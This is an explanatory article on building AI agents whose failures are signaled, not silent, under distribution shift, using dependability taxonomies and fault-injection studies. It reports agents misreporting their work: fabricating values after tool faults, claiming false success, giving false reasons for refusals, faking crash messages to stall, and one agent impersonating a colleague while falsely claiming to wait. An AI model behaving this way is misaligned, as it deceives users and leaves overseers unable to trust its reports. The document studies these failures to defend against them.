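# Designing AI agents to fail loudly rather than silently under distribution shift

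## What counts as a loud or a silent failure?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment service, and reading what they return. Engineers call an agent's failure *loud* when it comes with a warning, such as the agent stopping, reporting that it could not finish, or handing the case to a person. They call it *silent* when the agent gives no warning and delivers a wrong result that looks right.

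The distinction between loud and silent failures matters most under *distribution shift*, when an agent meets conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. Old test results are then a poor guide to how often the agent fails, so the people who rely on it need another way to find out.

Most of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems whose service people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the field's main definitions, which came out of an effort that began with a joint committee in 1980.

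### Agents, harnesses and tool results

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that lets it act is called the *harness*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. According to the guide, anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. It counts the system prompt and the tool descriptions as "scaffolding", a word Anthropic uses as a synonym for harness. The wider sense suits the study of failures better, since an outdated tool description can do as much damage as a bug in the loop.

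Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes that loop. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes). The model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The harness runs the operation, adds the output as a new message and sends the whole conversation back. The model may then make another request, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

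The model does not access the database or the payment service directly. It works from the text in its context, which consists of descriptions written in advance and whatever the harness passed back. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* prescribes a format in which a returned result has content and an optional flag, which the harness sets when the tool has failed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting models to outside tools, includes the same flag. If the flag is absent and neither the description nor the content shows that anything has changed, the model has no evidence of the change in its context.

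People seldom watch an agent while it acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic systems partly as systems that act far more often than humans oversee them.

### From fault to failure

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. Its refund tool sends an order number and an amount to an outside payment service. The tool's description specifies that the model should write the amount in dollars, such as 40.00 for a forty-dollar kettle. One night the payment service switches from dollars to cents, so the same amount should now be written as 4000, but nobody updates the description.

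In the strict version of the story, the service rejects any amount with a decimal point and returns an error message that the amount must be a whole number of cents. In the lenient version, the service reads 40.00 as 40, pays the customer 40 cents, and returns a message that a refund of 40 succeeded. The agent takes the 40 to mean dollars and tells the customer that $40 is on its way.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A *failure* is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error.

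In the lenient version, the fault is the outdated description, which lies dormant until the first refund request after the switch activates it. The payment record then holds 40 cents, and the agent's context holds a confirmation that the model misreads. This is an error but not yet a failure. If the shop compared payments with orders each night before any money left, staff could correct the record and prevent the failure, and many errors end this way. Without that check, the customer gets 40 cents and a false message, and the agent has failed. One system's failure can then become a fault in the next. The shop's accounts draw on the agent's ticket, so they now overstate the refund by $39.60.

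In this scheme, a system fails when it doesn't do what it is for, even if it follows its written specification, which may describe that purpose badly. The lenient payment service does what its new manual prescribes, but the customer is still $39.60 short. "Error" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. An error message is a sign that something has detected an error, and an undetected error is *latent*. The strict service turns the agent's mistake into a detected error at once, while the lenient one leaves the error latent.

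Both versions have counterparts among real services. Designers of APIs, the interfaces through which programs call a service, call handling strict when the service rejects invalid input and lenient when it ignores it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered values to commercial services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the rule in a form that software can check, the service correctly reported an error in all 111 cases. When only a sentence in the documentation stated the rule, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. One people-search service found 28,417 vice presidents at companies of 51 to 200 employees when the request wrote the range as "51,200". When the request used "51-200", the service ignored the size filter, reported success and returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit.

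The perfect score for checkable rules shows how well written rules work when software enforces them, but it is weaker evidence about the vendors' own systems. Every call went through one intermediary that validates requests against the schema before the vendor receives them, and Li and colleagues count its rejections as honest errors. Also, only 15.2% of the parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had any machine-checkable constraint.

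### Four outcomes

An agent's work can end in four ways, because the service can be correct or incorrect, and in either case a warning may or may not go out.

| Outcome | Term | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and quiet | Correct service | The customer gets $40 and no alarm sounds. |
| Failed and signaled | Signaled (loud) failure | The service rejects 40.00. The agent reports that no refund has gone out and passes the case to staff. |
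| Failed and unsignaled | Unsignaled (silent) failure | The customer gets 40 cents. The agent reports a refund of $40. |
| Correct but alarmed | False alarm | The agent sends 4000 and the customer gets $40, but a check compares 4000 with the order total of 40.00 and warns of an overpayment. |

The strict service does not always lead to the second row, because the model may read the message, send 4000 and finish the job without the customer noticing. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude retries an invalid request two or three times with corrections before apologizing to the user.

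Whether a run counts as "correct" or "failed" depends on the state of the world, whatever the agent claims in its last message. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### A signal needs a recipient

A warning makes a failure loud only if it reaches someone or something able to act on it, which a line in an unread log file does not. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of developer documentation, sorts errors by audience for this reason. A *tool error* comes back as an ordinary result with the error flag set, and the model reads it. A *protocol error* goes to the harness's code, and the model doesn't see it unless the harness passes it on, which the specification allows. Suppose the payment company also renames its refund tool. The agent's next call then names an unknown tool,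 which the specification classes as a protocol error. If the harness only logs that error and carries on, the model isn't told that its request failed.

Recipients can also fail to recognize a warning because of its form. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes "soft failures", in which a service returns the success code 200 OK with a message such as "Service under maintenance". Software that checks only the code misses the failure, and agents often mistake the message for a proper answer.

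A loud failure can become silent wherever one system hands its result to another. The strict payment service reports its failure to the agent, but if the agent then tells the customer that the money is on its way, the failure is silent for the customer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, observed agents that stated invented results even though the tool's error message was in their context. They also point out that after a silent tool fault, there is no error message to reflect on. The payment failure still counts as silent if the customer complains a week later, because no part of the system reported it.

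### What distribution shift changes

Statisticians describe distribution shift in terms of an input *x* and its right answer *y*. Here, *x* is a customer's request together with everything the agent knows about it, and *y* is the action the agent should take. The joint probability of *x* and *y* can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

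In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between an input and its right answer, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of a program that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. For the refund agent, the shift might be a wave of requests in Portuguese.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each right answer, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs that belong to each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. After a bad batch of kettles, for example, a third of all claims might deserve a refund, up from one in twenty, though the justified claims still read like last year's. An agent that has learned to doubt claims will now reject too many justified ones.

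*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between the input and the right answer, p(y | x). The refund example is a case of it, since the email, the order and the tool description are the same as last week, but the correct call has changed from 40.00 to 4000. A statistical comparison of new requests with old ones might pick up the Portuguese emails, but it would find nothing unusual about this refund request. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because the change is outside anything the system learned, and concludes that the system needs fresh information about the new relation, possibly as new labeled examples. The strict service's error message provides such information when the agent needs it. The lenient service's response is misleading, because every "succeeded" looks like confirmation of the old format.

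These definitions come from systems that handle each input separately. An agent's inputs include the results of its own earlier steps. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's shifts as cascading because one odd tool result enters the history and affects every later decision.

Tools and data formats are the most obvious things that can change. Lv and colleagues distinguish a tool that has a new name but does the same job from one that keeps its name but behaves differently. In one of their tests, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 multiplies by 0.1 instead. This resembles the switch from dollars to cents, except that their tool description states the new rule. Renaming tends to cause louder failures. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renames a tool from Go to NavigateTo, and its test environment answers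 a call in the old form with "Invalid tool format". The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends that servers that declare support for change notifications send them to subscribed clients when their list of tools changes. That recommendation doesn't cover a payment service that changes its unit but keeps the same list of tools.

Conditions can also change in the middle of a job. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several redundant tools and secretly switched which group was reliable during the session. Less capable models often didn't call the reliable group, while the strongest kept calling it alongside the others.

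The agent can also change while its environment stays the same. When a developer replaces the model with a newer version, the prompts and checks around it stay tuned to the old one. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists model upgrades, along with prompt tweaks and tool schema changes, as changes to test for harm. New users are another source of shift. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) names changing patient populations and evolving clinical guidelines, which are roughly covariate shift and concept shift, respectively, and warns of "silent degradation" where nobody monitors for them.

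Finally, agents create new situations by acting. Syed and colleagues consider shift especially difficult for agents because of this feedback. The effect predates agents. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that using a predictor in a decision can by itself change the relation between inputs and outcomes, even when the distribution of inputs stays the same. In the shop, the underpaid customers write back, so the agent now meets tickets marked "refunded" from people who insist that they got almost nothing. This combination was rare or absent when the developers tested the agent, and the agent's own silent failures produced it.

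### "Fail-silent" is a virtue, "silent failure" a defect

The word "silent" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure silent when the system delivers no service at all, as when a computer in a network stops sending messages. A *fail-silent* system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all silent in this sense. Engineers work to build such systems because any output that arrives is then correct. A fail-silent payment service that could not interpret 40.00 would pay nothing and return nothing.

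People who run services and build agents mean something else by "silent failure." *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) applies the term to a catalog service that receives two search conditions, ignores one because the documentation has its name slightly wrong, and returns a count based only on the other. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses it for errors that stay undisclosed, and adds that a harmless limitation in a tool can become a serious error when an agent treats partial output as complete evidence. In these cases there is output but no warning. From here on, "silent failure" means an unsignaled failure, and "fail-silent" keeps its older sense of correct output or none.

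A fail-silent component can still cause a silent failure later in the system. Anthropic's format allows a tool result with no content and no error flag, so when a service doesn't respond, a harness can pass the model an empty but valid reply. The refund agent may then take that reply as approval and tell the customer that the money is coming. The harness can prevent this by treating a missing answer as a fault, for example by setting a time limit and raising the error flag when it runs out.

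## Which kinds of failure do fault-tolerant systems distinguish, and where do agents fall?

A time limit catches an answer that never arrives, but not a wrong answer that arrives on time. Because different failures need different defenses, engineers of fault-tolerant systems start by listing the kinds of failure they expect. Avižienis and colleagues sort failures by what the users of a service perceive. They ask what is wrong with the service, whether it gives a warning, whether all users perceive the same thing, and how much harm follows. Users can be people or other programs. In the refund example, the agent's users include the customer, the accounting software and the staff who read its tickets.

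### Four views of a bad refund

The *failure domain* is what is wrong with the service. In a *content failure*, the information or result is wrong, as when an agent refunds a customer 40 cents instead of $40 for a kettle. In a *timing failure*, the result comes too early or too late. The agent might pay the full $40 before the customer has returned the kettle, or three weeks after the shop's deadline for refunds.

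When both content and timing are wrong, the failure is a *halt* if the system's visible activity stops and *erratic* if activity continues but makes no sense. In a halt, the customer's screen might read "processing your refund" forever, or the agent might send nothing at all, which Avižienis and colleagues treat as a special case. In an erratic failure, the agent might send a dozen notices about one refund, each with a different amount.

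*Detectability* distinguishes signaled from unsignaled failures. A failure can go unsignaled even when some component noticed the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifying agent that noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. If such a note appears only in the agents' own messages, the failure is silent for the user.

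*Consistency* matters when a system has two or more users. The 40-cent refund is a consistent failure for the customer and the accounting software because the agent reports $40 to both. If the agent told the customer $40 but wrote 40 cents on the ticket, the failure would be *inconsistent*, or *Byzantine*. In one respect an inconsistent failure is easier to find, because anyone who compares the message with the ticket will notice the mismatch. That comparison would not reveal the error if both contained the same false figure.

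The last viewpoint is *severity*. A failure is *minor* if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and *catastrophic* if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. A customer who is $39.60 short on a $40 refund has suffered a minor failure. If the payment service had instead switched from cents to dollars, the agent would still write 4000, and the shop would refund $4,000 for a $40 kettle. The loss would be about a hundred times the value of the refund, although the fault would again be an outdated description. Minor failures can also add up, and Avižienis and colleagues call it a *dependability failure* when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable.

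Failures that are harder to detect tend to do more damage because they last longer. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogs failures in gateways, the software that routes requests to several model providers. In one silent case, two simultaneous requests in the same conversation each saved their own copy of the history, so one turn vanished while every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh decided against a separate severity scale because they found that detectability almost entirely determined severity. Their catalog has only five entries, though, and quick detection doesn't always limit the damage, such as when an agent has already issued a mistaken $4,000 refund.

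### Systems named for the way they fail

Designers cannot prevent every failure, but they can restrict how a system fails. Avižienis and colleagues call a system *fail-controlled* if it fails only in the modes its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent. There are several narrower terms for particular restrictions.

| Term | To an acceptable extent, all failures are... | A refund agent of this kind |
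|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop (or fail-halt) | halts | stops work when it cannot continue correctly |
| Fail-passive | halts with stuck output | leaves the ticket at its last status |
| Fail-silent | halts with no output | sends no payment and no message |
| Fail-safe | minor | may pay late or slightly too little, but never pays out thousands by mistake |

None of these definitions requires a warning. A fail-safe agent could quietly underpay every customer by a few cents. Other writers do include detection in "fail-stop." Gärtner's *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* describes a fail-stop processor as one that crashes in a way its neighbors can easily detect. Similarly, in lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, clients can tell when a fail-stop server has halted, but not when a fail-silent server has. From here on, "fail-stop" includes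 detectability, because an agent that stops without anyone noticing has not failed loudly.

### What a client may assume

In 1991 the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian argued that a server's specification should describe its *failure semantics*, the set of ways it is likely to fail, as well as its normal behavior. Programmers who write clients, the programs that use the server, need to know its failure semantics because the right response to a missing or odd reply depends on what may have gone wrong.

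Cristian's main classes can be arranged from the narrowest to the widest:

- *Crash*: the server stops replying and stays silent until someone restarts it.
- *Omission*: the server fails to reply to some requests.
- *Timing*: replies can come outside the agreed time. A missing reply counts as infinitely late.
- *Arbitrary*: anything can happen, including a wrong reply.

Each class roughly contains the ones above it. The nesting is imperfect because a server that loses part of its memory in a crash can fail after the restart in ways that are not omission failures. Limiting a system's failures to a narrower class is a stronger guarantee because it rules out more kinds of failure.

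The weaker a service's guarantees, the more its client must do to handle failures. Suppose the harness looks up the kettle's price in an order database before each refund. If the database can fail only by crashing, one missed reply means it will not answer later requests either, so the harness switches to a backup. If the database can drop individual replies, the harness should retry before switching. If replies can be late, the answer to an old request may arrive after the harness has sent a new one, so the harness must number its requests and discard stale answers. If the database can return a wrong price, retries and numbering do not help, so the harness must check the price against another source.

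Storage requirements rise in the same way. Two copies of the data are enough if a faulty copy returns nothing, because the client can read the other one. If a faulty copy can return a wrong value, the client needs three so that two can outvote it. In fault-tolerant systems of Cristian's time, the overhead of managing redundant servers could be as low as 15% when they could only crash or run late, and as high as 80% of total throughput when they could fail arbitrarily.

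The server's designer can do some of this work instead. For example, memory with error-detecting codes detects most corrupted values and returns an error, so the client gets no value rather than a wrong one. Without such a check, a component that relies on a server with arbitrary failures will usually have arbitrary failures itself.

No guarantee about how a component fails is absolute. In one of Cristian's examples, a memory returns an undetected wrong value at most once in 10^19 reads. A designer who can accept one wrong value in 10^18 reads can assume that this memory fails only by omitting replies, but a designer who can accept only one in 10^20 cannot. Engineers call the probability that a failing component fails in the assumed way *assumption coverage*.

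### Where agent behaviors fall

Recent taxonomies of agent failures mostly sort them by cause and location. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies 1,196 episodes from the code-sharing site GitHub by responsibility, failure type, workflow stage and agent capability. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) covers fault types, symptoms and root causes, and concludes that weak error handling and limited logging obscure the causes of many faults. Such schemes help developers repair an agent, but people who rely on the agent need to know what it can output.

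Causes and symptoms do not correspond one to one. Wang and colleagues found five kinds of cause behind runs with the symptom "incorrect verification", from invented facts to garbled task descriptions. The older classes, which describe what users receive, are therefore still useful. Six common agent behaviors fit into them as follows.

| Behavior | Failure domain | Narrowest of Cristian's classes | Loud if... |
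|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed run | Halt | Crash | the harness reports the crash |
| Exhausted step budget | Halt | Omission | the harness reports the job as unfinished |
| Refusal | Content | Omission, if nothing has changed | the refusal reaches someone who can act on it |
| Skipped subtask | Content for the whole job | Omission for the subtask | the final report names the missing part |
| Fabricated value | Content | Arbitrary | a warning accompanies the value |
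| Different stories to user and log | Content, inconsistent | Arbitrary | a check compares the two and raises an alarm |

A **crashed run** can leave work unfinished, although it ought to be the easiest case because ordinary code can detect an error from the model provider. The classical crash model assumes that the server works correctly until it halts and leaves nothing half done that matters to the client. An agent, however, may crash after paying the customer but before updating the ticket. If the harness then starts a new run with no memory of the payment, the agent may pay again. Cristian calls a restart in a fixed initial state, regardless of what came before, an *amnesia crash*.

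The harness can also turn a crash, which guarantees no output, into a worse failure that guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a hand-built team of agents from the public benchmark Who&When. In 26 of them, the provider's content filter had rejected a call by the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The count comes from a text search, so it does not depend on anyone's judgment about what went wrong.

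Conversely, an agent's text can imitate a crash that never happened. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, report a deployment test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When a user threatened that the connection would "die", the agent replied with what looked like Python error messages, including memory addresses. The system had no such errors, and the agent resumed normal service a few messages later. This was a content failure that looked like a halt. In later controlled tests, the same model produced no fake obstacles in 360 turns when the researchers left it honest ways to respond, but it began producing them after they removed some of those options. The incident is a good reason to take crash reports from the harness's code rather than the model's text.

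An **exhausted step budget** usually produces a halt, but the agent can look busy until then. In a simulated software company described by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The service was stuck from the user's perspective, but a monitor that checked only for activity would have classified the agent as healthy. Halting prevents further damage but doesn't reverse earlier changes, so the account kept its new name after the run ended.

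The two classifications can differ on a **refusal**. The agent replies on time but doesn't provide the service the customer asked for, so Avižienis and colleagues' scheme classes the refusal as a signaled content failure. In Cristian's terms, a server has omission semantics if it either does its job or reports an exception and changes nothing. After such an exception, the client can try another route without cleaning up first.

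The reason an agent gives for refusing matters too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's replies after a tool has returned nothing usable. An *honest report* withholds the value and says that the tool failed. An *unfaithful refusal* also withholds the value but gives a false reason, for example that the agent cannot access account balances when the account service has returned unusable data. The customer learns that there is no answer, so the failure is loud, but staff who believe the stated reason won't look for the fault in the account service.

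How a **skipped subtask** is classified depends on whether one looks at the subtask or the whole job. Suppose the customer asks for a refund and to cancel a second order, and the agent only makes the refund. The missing cancellation is an omission, while the job as a whole has the wrong content. If the agent reports that the cancellation is still open, the system has signaled what Avižienis and colleagues would call a *partial failure*. If the agent reports that everything is done, this is *false success*, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment.

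A fabricated value is a content failure, and so is a corrupted value that the agent repeats as if it were an answer. Sethi and colleagues distinguish both from a *hedged* reply, in which the agent states the value but warns that it may be unreliable. However, accounting software that extracts only the number from the reply loses the warning.

Agents also act, so it is useful that Cristian's scheme divides wrong replies into *value failures*, where the output is wrong, and *state transition failures*, where the server's state changes incorrectly. The message about $40 is a value failure, and the payment of 40 cents is a state transition failure. Correcting the message would not change the payment.

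An agent that **reports one thing to the user and another to the log** has a Byzantine fault in the strict sense. The 25 crashed runs with invented answers come close to a real example, because the log contained the provider's error but anyone who read only the last line saw an answer. The harness caused the inconsistency in those runs.

Wrong output appears to be more common than missing output. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, 72 ended with a wrong result and 23 with no answer. A language model classified the failures without a human check, and the tasks were mostly benchmark questions, so the ratio may differ elsewhere. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, similarly reports that most failures were errors of meaning and that runs often finished without any hard error signal. A client therefore has no guarantee that an agent will either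 answer correctly or stop. Assuming so is reasonable only if something around the model, such as a check of the payment against the order, blocks wrong results before they leave the system.

### Is "fail-plausible" a new class?

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) argues that language-generating systems have their own class of failure. A *fail-plausible* system turns an internal error into false output that is coherent and fits the context. Wu derived the term from four incidents in a personal-assistant agent that had been in continuous use for several months.

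One of them began with a malformed character in a nightly job that looked for themes in about 290 notes. The character cut a request short, and the receiving software returned an error code. A logging function then wrote the error message into the job's data channel, so the next step, a model told to look for patterns, received it as a finding. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

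The older taxonomy already covers the digest as an unsignaled content failure, because its content was wrong and no warning came with it. Avižienis and colleagues treat how the wrong content arose separately, as a question about faults and errors. In 2004 they also complained about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction" of supposedly new concepts for familiar threats. Some of Wu's own cases also make the boundaries of the proposed class unclear. In one, no model was involved, and a simple fallback script output leftover headings as a weekly review. In another, there was no internal error to transform. A model received a correct but unlabeled list of research papers and inferred that the user's project had released a new version.

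Wu argues that fail-plausible is a separate class by comparing it with *gray failure*, in which part of a cloud system degrades while its failure detectors report that it is healthy. The detector in a gray failure lacks a signal, whereas a fail-plausible system gives the reader false evidence that all is well. Simple checks catch many randomly corrupted numbers, which often break a format or fall outside a sensible range, but checks of form and plausibility are much weaker against a model's output because the model fits it to the context. The nightly job had detected its error and produced a message about it, so developers did not need a better detector. The most important repair was a single redirection that kept log messages out of the data.

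The case against a new class is stronger for users. They receive an unsignaled content failure and can defend against it as they would against any other arbitrary failure, by checking an independent source. The term is more useful to developers because it identifies a way a detected error becomes a silent failure. But the name "fail-plausible" is misleading because it resembles "fail-silent" and "fail-safe", which describe properties users can rely on, and it describes no such property. It is unclear how common the pattern is, since Wu studied one system and classified the incidents with an AI assistant, without independent reviewers.

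### Tasks without a specification

All these classes depend on someone being able to tell correct service from incorrect service. This is easy for a refund but much harder when the shop's owner asks an agent for a report on the kettle market. If the agent leaves out a small manufacturer, the owner may consider this a serious gap while a colleague considers it good editing. If they cannot agree on whether the report failed, they also cannot agree on whether the agent should have warned them.

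Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognize some only afterward, by their consequences. Late recognition is acceptable in an investigation, but a monitor has to flag a failure while the agent is working.

Even when a task has a known answer, it can be unclear whether an agent failed, or how. *MAESTRO* gave several judge models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions of failure, and the judges could still disagree about what kind of failure had occurred. Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 test questions about fictional company data, each with a tool to look up the answer. They left 336 of these out of their main analysis because the questions turned out to ask for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal on that ground would have been truthful.

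One response is to write a specification for each task. Wang and colleagues define it as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the condition the final state must meet, I is a set of invariants, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is its budget. For the refund, G could be that the payment record shows $40 refunded to the right customer. The invariants in I could include the rule that refunds never exceed the price paid. A would contain the refund tool but not the tool that edits orders, and B might allow 20 tool calls.

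Wang and colleagues also define *safe termination*, in which the agent abstains or hands the task over in a way that the specification permits. A refusal is therefore a failure only if the specification doesn't permit it. If the shop's rules say a person must handle every refund above $500, an agent that hands over a $600 case has delivered correct service, but one that hands over a $40 case for no reason has failed, though loudly.

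The market report has no precise G, but other parts of its specification can be precise. The owner can require that every sales figure appear in a document the agent opened, that the agent not write to competitors, and that it stop after two hours. An invented sales figure is then a silent failure, whatever anyone thinks of the report's quality. The objection therefore limits how much of an open-ended task the failure classes can cover, but they still apply to the parts that are specified precisely.

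### The loose use of "Byzantine"

Avižienis and colleagues reserve "Byzantine" for failures that different users perceive differently. Gärtner uses it for processors that behave in arbitrary, even malevolent, ways. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) broadens the term further, counting an agent as "Faulty Byzantine" if it follows the protocol but gives wrong or noisy answers because of internal errors, limited capability or uncertainty. By that definition, the refund agent is Byzantine when it misreads a confirmation and tells everyone the same wrong amount.

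The definition is broad because the other agents in a group cannot tell an honest mistake from manipulation, so a designer may prefer to prepare for both. But the label "Byzantine" can suggest the wrong remedy, which is a Byzantine agreement protocol. These protocols ensure that the working members of a group settle on the same value even if some members send conflicting messages. They don't ensure that the value is true, so they wouldn't help the refund agent's users, who already agree on the figure of $40.

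*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and treats wrong model answers as "crash faults" because they are not malicious. This lets its designers use fewer copies of the agent than Byzantine protocols require. Their system still compares the copies' answers by majority vote, which would be unnecessary for true crash faults, because a component that can only crash never returns a wrong answer. An agent can return one without any malice, for example by paying a customer 40 cents and reporting $40.

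## What do agents do when a tool fails or returns wrong data?

To learn what agents actually do when something goes wrong, and not just what they could do, researchers break the agents' tools on purpose, a method called *fault injection*, and record how each run ends.

Kaynar and colleagues studied tool failures in RetryRealistic, a testbed where agents work with real files and databases and a small local web server. It has 30 tasks, each with a known right answer and a second way to reach it. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. During a run, the testbed makes one chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of working. The others persist however many times the agent retries.

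Four models produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the right one. It marked an answer *correct* if the result was right, *fabricated* if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and an *honest failure* if it reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

The "fabricated" label includes wrong answers in which the agent invented nothing. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750, with no warning. The "honest failure" label includes runs that ended without any answer, which are loud failures only if the harness reports them.

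| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Success rates are a poor guide to how an agent fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When Haiku did not get the right answer, it was slightly more likely to give a wrong one than to admit failure.

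The kind of fault mattered as well:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data, reported as success | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script exits with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
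| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than twice the rate of any other fault. Even DeepSeek-V4, which rarely fabricated otherwise, did so in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. For fabrication, the difference is modest, with the type of fault explaining 6.1% of the variance and the model 3.8%. Most of the variance comes from other sources, such as differences between tasks or chance.

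The 38.3% fabrication rate is probably too low for data that are actually incomplete, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired, for example when the result had only one row to begin with. But the published results don't include a fabrication rate for runs with working tools, so the agents might have given some of the wrong answers anyway.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate answers through *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when they first arrive and builds its answer on them. Another plausible explanation is pressure, where the agent keeps retrying a broken call, error messages accumulate in its context, and it invents an answer before its step budget runs out.

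The retry data are evidence against the pressure explanation. Among runs with a persistent fault, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it at most once. The agents that retried three or more times failed honestly in 82.2% of cases.

These figures do not show that retrying makes agents honest. A call that returns truncated data does not visibly fail, so runs with this fault tend to fall in the low-retry group regardless of how the agent assesses the data. When access was denied, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

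Kaynar and colleagues therefore looked separately at truncated and malformed data and counted how often the agent repeated the affected call itself. In 554 of 609 runs the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is consistent with silent ingestion but doesn't prove it, since an agent that distrusted the data and went straight to another source wouldn't have repeated the call either. Switching sources was the better choice, because a repeated call would have returned faulty data again.

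A further experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same.

| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial result | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Since everything else was equal, the content of the reply must have caused the difference. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with the partial result and in none with the denial. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, fabricated in 37% of runs with the partial result and in 33% with the denial, even though the denial made clear that there was no data.

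The rate of honest failure hardly changed between the three conditions. When the denial was clear, agents mostly gave correct answers instead of fabricating them, because the denial prompted them to take the other route. The 78.1% rate of honest failure after permission errors in the main experiment must therefore have another explanation. Part of the explanation is that the testbed stopped agents from changing the file's permissions. With this restriction lifted, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Whether an agent should be free to override an access restriction is a separate question.

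Tool designers have good reason to make a tool return an error when data are incomplete. Checking the agent's answer afterward is difficult. A monitor that compared answers with tool outputs did little to catch errors caused by truncated data, because the wrong total followed from the rows the agent had received.

### Noticing a fault

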